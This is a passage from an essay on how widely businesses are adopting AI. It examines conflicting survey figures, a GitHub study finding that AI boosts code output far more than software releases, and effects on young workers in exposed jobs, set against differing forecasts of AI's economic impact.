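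Narayanan and Kapoor think the important limits are outside the AI system, so better AI design can't remove them. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Engineers could design a better system, but many organisations would have to agree to change at the same time. A much more capable AI might help them agree. Nobody has such an AI, so adoption figures from 2026 can't settle whether it would.

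Those figures are also a poor test of the AI Futures Project's main scenario, which depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A few companies could use AI to speed up their own research and reach superintelligence even if most restaurants had never used AI. The surveys are more relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the wider economy.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

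Surveys of American businesses differ widely on how many use AI. The Census Bureau surveys a large sample every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the bureau's results with a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

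| What the survey counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census) | June 2025 | about 9% |
| US firms using AI in any business function (Census) | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same question | early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same question, weighted by employment | winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
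| Firms using AI, according to their executives | published February 2026 | 69% |
| Small firms in Goldman Sachs's programme | August 2026 | 86% |

The jump in the Census figures during 2025 came largely from a change in the survey question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the different wordings. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a builder who used a chatbot only to write advertisements could honestly answer no. It then asked about "any of its business functions". Because of this change, which Federal Reserve (2026) also notes, the 9 and 17.3 per cent figures are not comparable.

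In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of responses to the old question, in which AI use among the largest companies fell from around 14 per cent in July to 12 per cent. With the new wording, use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 41 per cent in October. Nobody asked the old question during that time, so we can't tell whether the earlier fall was real.

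The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. The new wording seems to have made little difference. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census series by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.2 and 25.0 per cent for the first two surveys with the new term.

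Between the two changes, the share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) still put the share between 17 and 20 per cent in May, which means much of the growth is recent. At the same pace, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029. Electric motors took about two decades to go from 5 to 50 per cent of factory power, but that figure measured how much work the motors did, whereas a firm counts as an AI user if anyone there used AI at least once in the previous two weeks.

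Counting firms also gives a small café as much weight as a large bank. If nine firms have ten employees each, a tenth firm has 110, and only the largest uses AI, 10 per cent of firms use AI but 55 per cent of workers work at one that does. This is why the Census share rises from 18 to 32 per cent when weighted by employment. Some workers also use AI without telling their managers, which would raise the individual figure but not the firm figure. The samples differ too. Goldman Sachs surveyed owners who had chosen to take a business course, and only about 10 per cent of businesses answered the Census Bureau's detailed questions on AI.

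User numbers have similar problems. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor's guide says that it had only about 200 million a year later, because the first users were curious people who try any new application. Growth continued after that, since Kokotajlo now puts the number of people who regularly talk to chatbots in the billions. These figures don't measure how long people use chatbots or what they use them for.

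AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters is how much users will pay for it. By that measure, AI is spreading quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, according to The Business Times, about double its level for 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September, though that figure is uncertain. Customers would not keep paying this much if they found AI useless, but companies can spend heavily on a technology for years before they get more done with it.

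### Trying AI, using it heavily and reorganising around it

A business may let its staff try AI, use it for a large part of their work, or reorganise the work so that AI changes what the business can produce. Most of the high adoption percentages measure whether staff have tried AI. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

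AI Futures Project objects to measuring AI's impact by hours of use, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. A short session can matter if it changes an important decision. But if AI is taking over a large share of ordinary work, that change should eventually show up in how people spend their time.

Firms still use AI narrowly. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 57 per cent of American firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions, usually including sales and marketing. Two thirds use it solely to help people with their existing tasks. Among firms that have replaced some tasks with AI, 71 per cent have replaced only a few.

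Few businesses have reorganised around AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 per cent of firms used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into core operations. But use is getting deeper. The share of AI-using firms that applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing material fell.

Large companies are more likely to use AI than small ones. In Willison's chart of the Census data, 41 per cent of companies with at least 250 employees used it in October 2026, compared with 23 per cent of those with fewer than five. But wider use need not mean higher profits. Reorganisation costs money before it saves any, so profits may come later. Competition may also force companies to pass the savings on to customers. The extra work may also not be worth much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this in law, where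 both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more filings and neither gains an advantage.

### Where programmers' gains went

Software is a good place to look for the missing gains because developers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

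They looked at three kinds of tool: *autocomplete*, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone and submit the result for review. Developers write lines of code in files, save related changes together as a *commit*, and then submit finished changes as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the main project. The team later publishes a *release*, a numbered version that people can use.

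| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3× |

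The last column adds the three effects together. Commits rose by about 180 per cent, but releases by only 30.

The steepest drop, from lines to files, may not be much of a loss, because agents tend to write longer code for the same job. The drop from pull requests to releases is more likely to be a real loss, because someone still has to review the changes, check that they work together and decide whether the product is ready. Demirer and colleagues call these human steps *weak links*, which limit the output of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

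They model each stage with a formula:

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

A is the factor by which the previous stage's output has grown, and G is the factor by which this stage's output grows if people at this stage work as before. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. This ρ implies a much tighter bottleneck than the −0.5 that Davidson assumed for AI research. Even if A becomes infinite, G is only about 1.59. Applied to all five later stages, the formula implies that releases rise by at most 9 per cent, however much code AI writes.

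Agents have already exceeded that limit, increasing releases by 20 per cent on top of the effect of autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help directly with later stages, and that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process. They warn that the model is highly stylised, but if it is roughly right, writing code faster has almost no further benefit, and future gains depend on whether AI can also review, test and publish code.

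The comparison between commits and releases probably exaggerates the loss. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks could double the improvements in each one without increasing the number of releases. The study also doesn't measure software quality directly and leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

The headline gain in coding is also somewhat exaggerated, because it averages percentage changes across developers. With agents that work alongside the developer, the least active quarter of developers made 217 per cent more commits, while the most active quarter made only 62 per cent more. Weighting each quarter by its commits before adoption cuts the average increase from 109 per cent to about 70 per cent.

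Developers are also publishing more new apps, but people aren't using new apps more. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, while total ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users.

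That conclusion may be slightly too strong. If the number of new apps rose from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number that reached ten would still have grown from 8,400 to 11,200. Some of the extra apps could have found small audiences by taking users from other apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people have no more time for apps. If time is the limit, even excellent software would not increase total use. Their data also cover barely a year of agents and leave out improvements to existing apps, which may account for most of the value.

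This study supports both sides. Among developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, soon after its release, the tool's effect on commits rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of this rise to the better model because the developers were the same people. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models do little to speed up the effects of adoption. But in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of reorganisation to take a long time, though software firms can do it without a regulator's approval.

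### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting employment comes from people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), reported that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to peers in less exposed jobs. AI is a plausible cause because it is good at the simple writing, coding and research that companies often give to new staff.

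This finding can be consistent with the surveys in which most firms report no effect on jobs, because a large fall in the number of young workers may barely change a firm's total workforce. If a company of 1,000 people employs 40 people under 26 instead of 50, its young workforce is 20 per cent smaller but its total workforce is only 1 per cent smaller. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 per cent of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6 per cent had cut jobs and 5 per cent had added some. Firms can also avoid visible job losses by hiring less. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off.

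The drop in junior employment could have other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Many of the most exposed jobs are in those companies, and firms that need to save money often stop hiring juniors first. Comparing young and older workers in the same firm helps rule out problems that affect everyone there, but not a general tendency to cut junior jobs first. Managers may also be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do in a few years, in which case forecasts of AI would be affecting employment before the technology does.

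If AI is the cause, the gap should persist after hiring recovers and grow fastest in jobs where new models have just become competent. If the gap closes when interest rates fall, AI was probably a minor factor. If it spread to experienced workers within a couple of years, that would be much stronger evidence of fast diffusion than the present gap is.

### What to watch

On average, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over three years, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Their employees expect employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. Researchers can check the executives' predictions in early 2029. A productivity gain near 1.4 per cent, or less than half a per cent a year, would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economic effects take decades, while a gain of 10 per cent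 would be very hard to reconcile with it.

Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed describes a US government working paper that compared such predictions with later results. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 per cent were using it. Firms may still be unable to predict AI's effects, which depend on models they haven't seen.

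In software, the gap between commits and releases should narrow if AI takes over review and testing. If it narrowed soon after each new model, in firms that had changed little else, that would support AI Futures Project's view. If it narrowed only in firms that had rebuilt their teams, the pattern would look more like the history of electric motors. Researchers would need to measure how much each release contains, or they could mistake larger releases for a bottleneck.

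In medicine and law, the number of professionals who use AI will soon be a poor measure of how much it has changed their work, because nearly all of them may use it for something. A better measure is whether hospitals, insurers and courts let AI make consequential decisions without a person approving each one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take a long time even after the systems are good enough.

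None of these signs would directly show whether a far more capable AI could remove the remaining barriers itself. That could only be tested after an AI company had automated nearly all of its research. Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about where the limits are if, several years later, clinical trials, planning permission and factory construction still took as long as before. If those delays also shrank quickly, the slow adoption of the 2020s would have been a poor guide to how fast more capable AI changes the economy.
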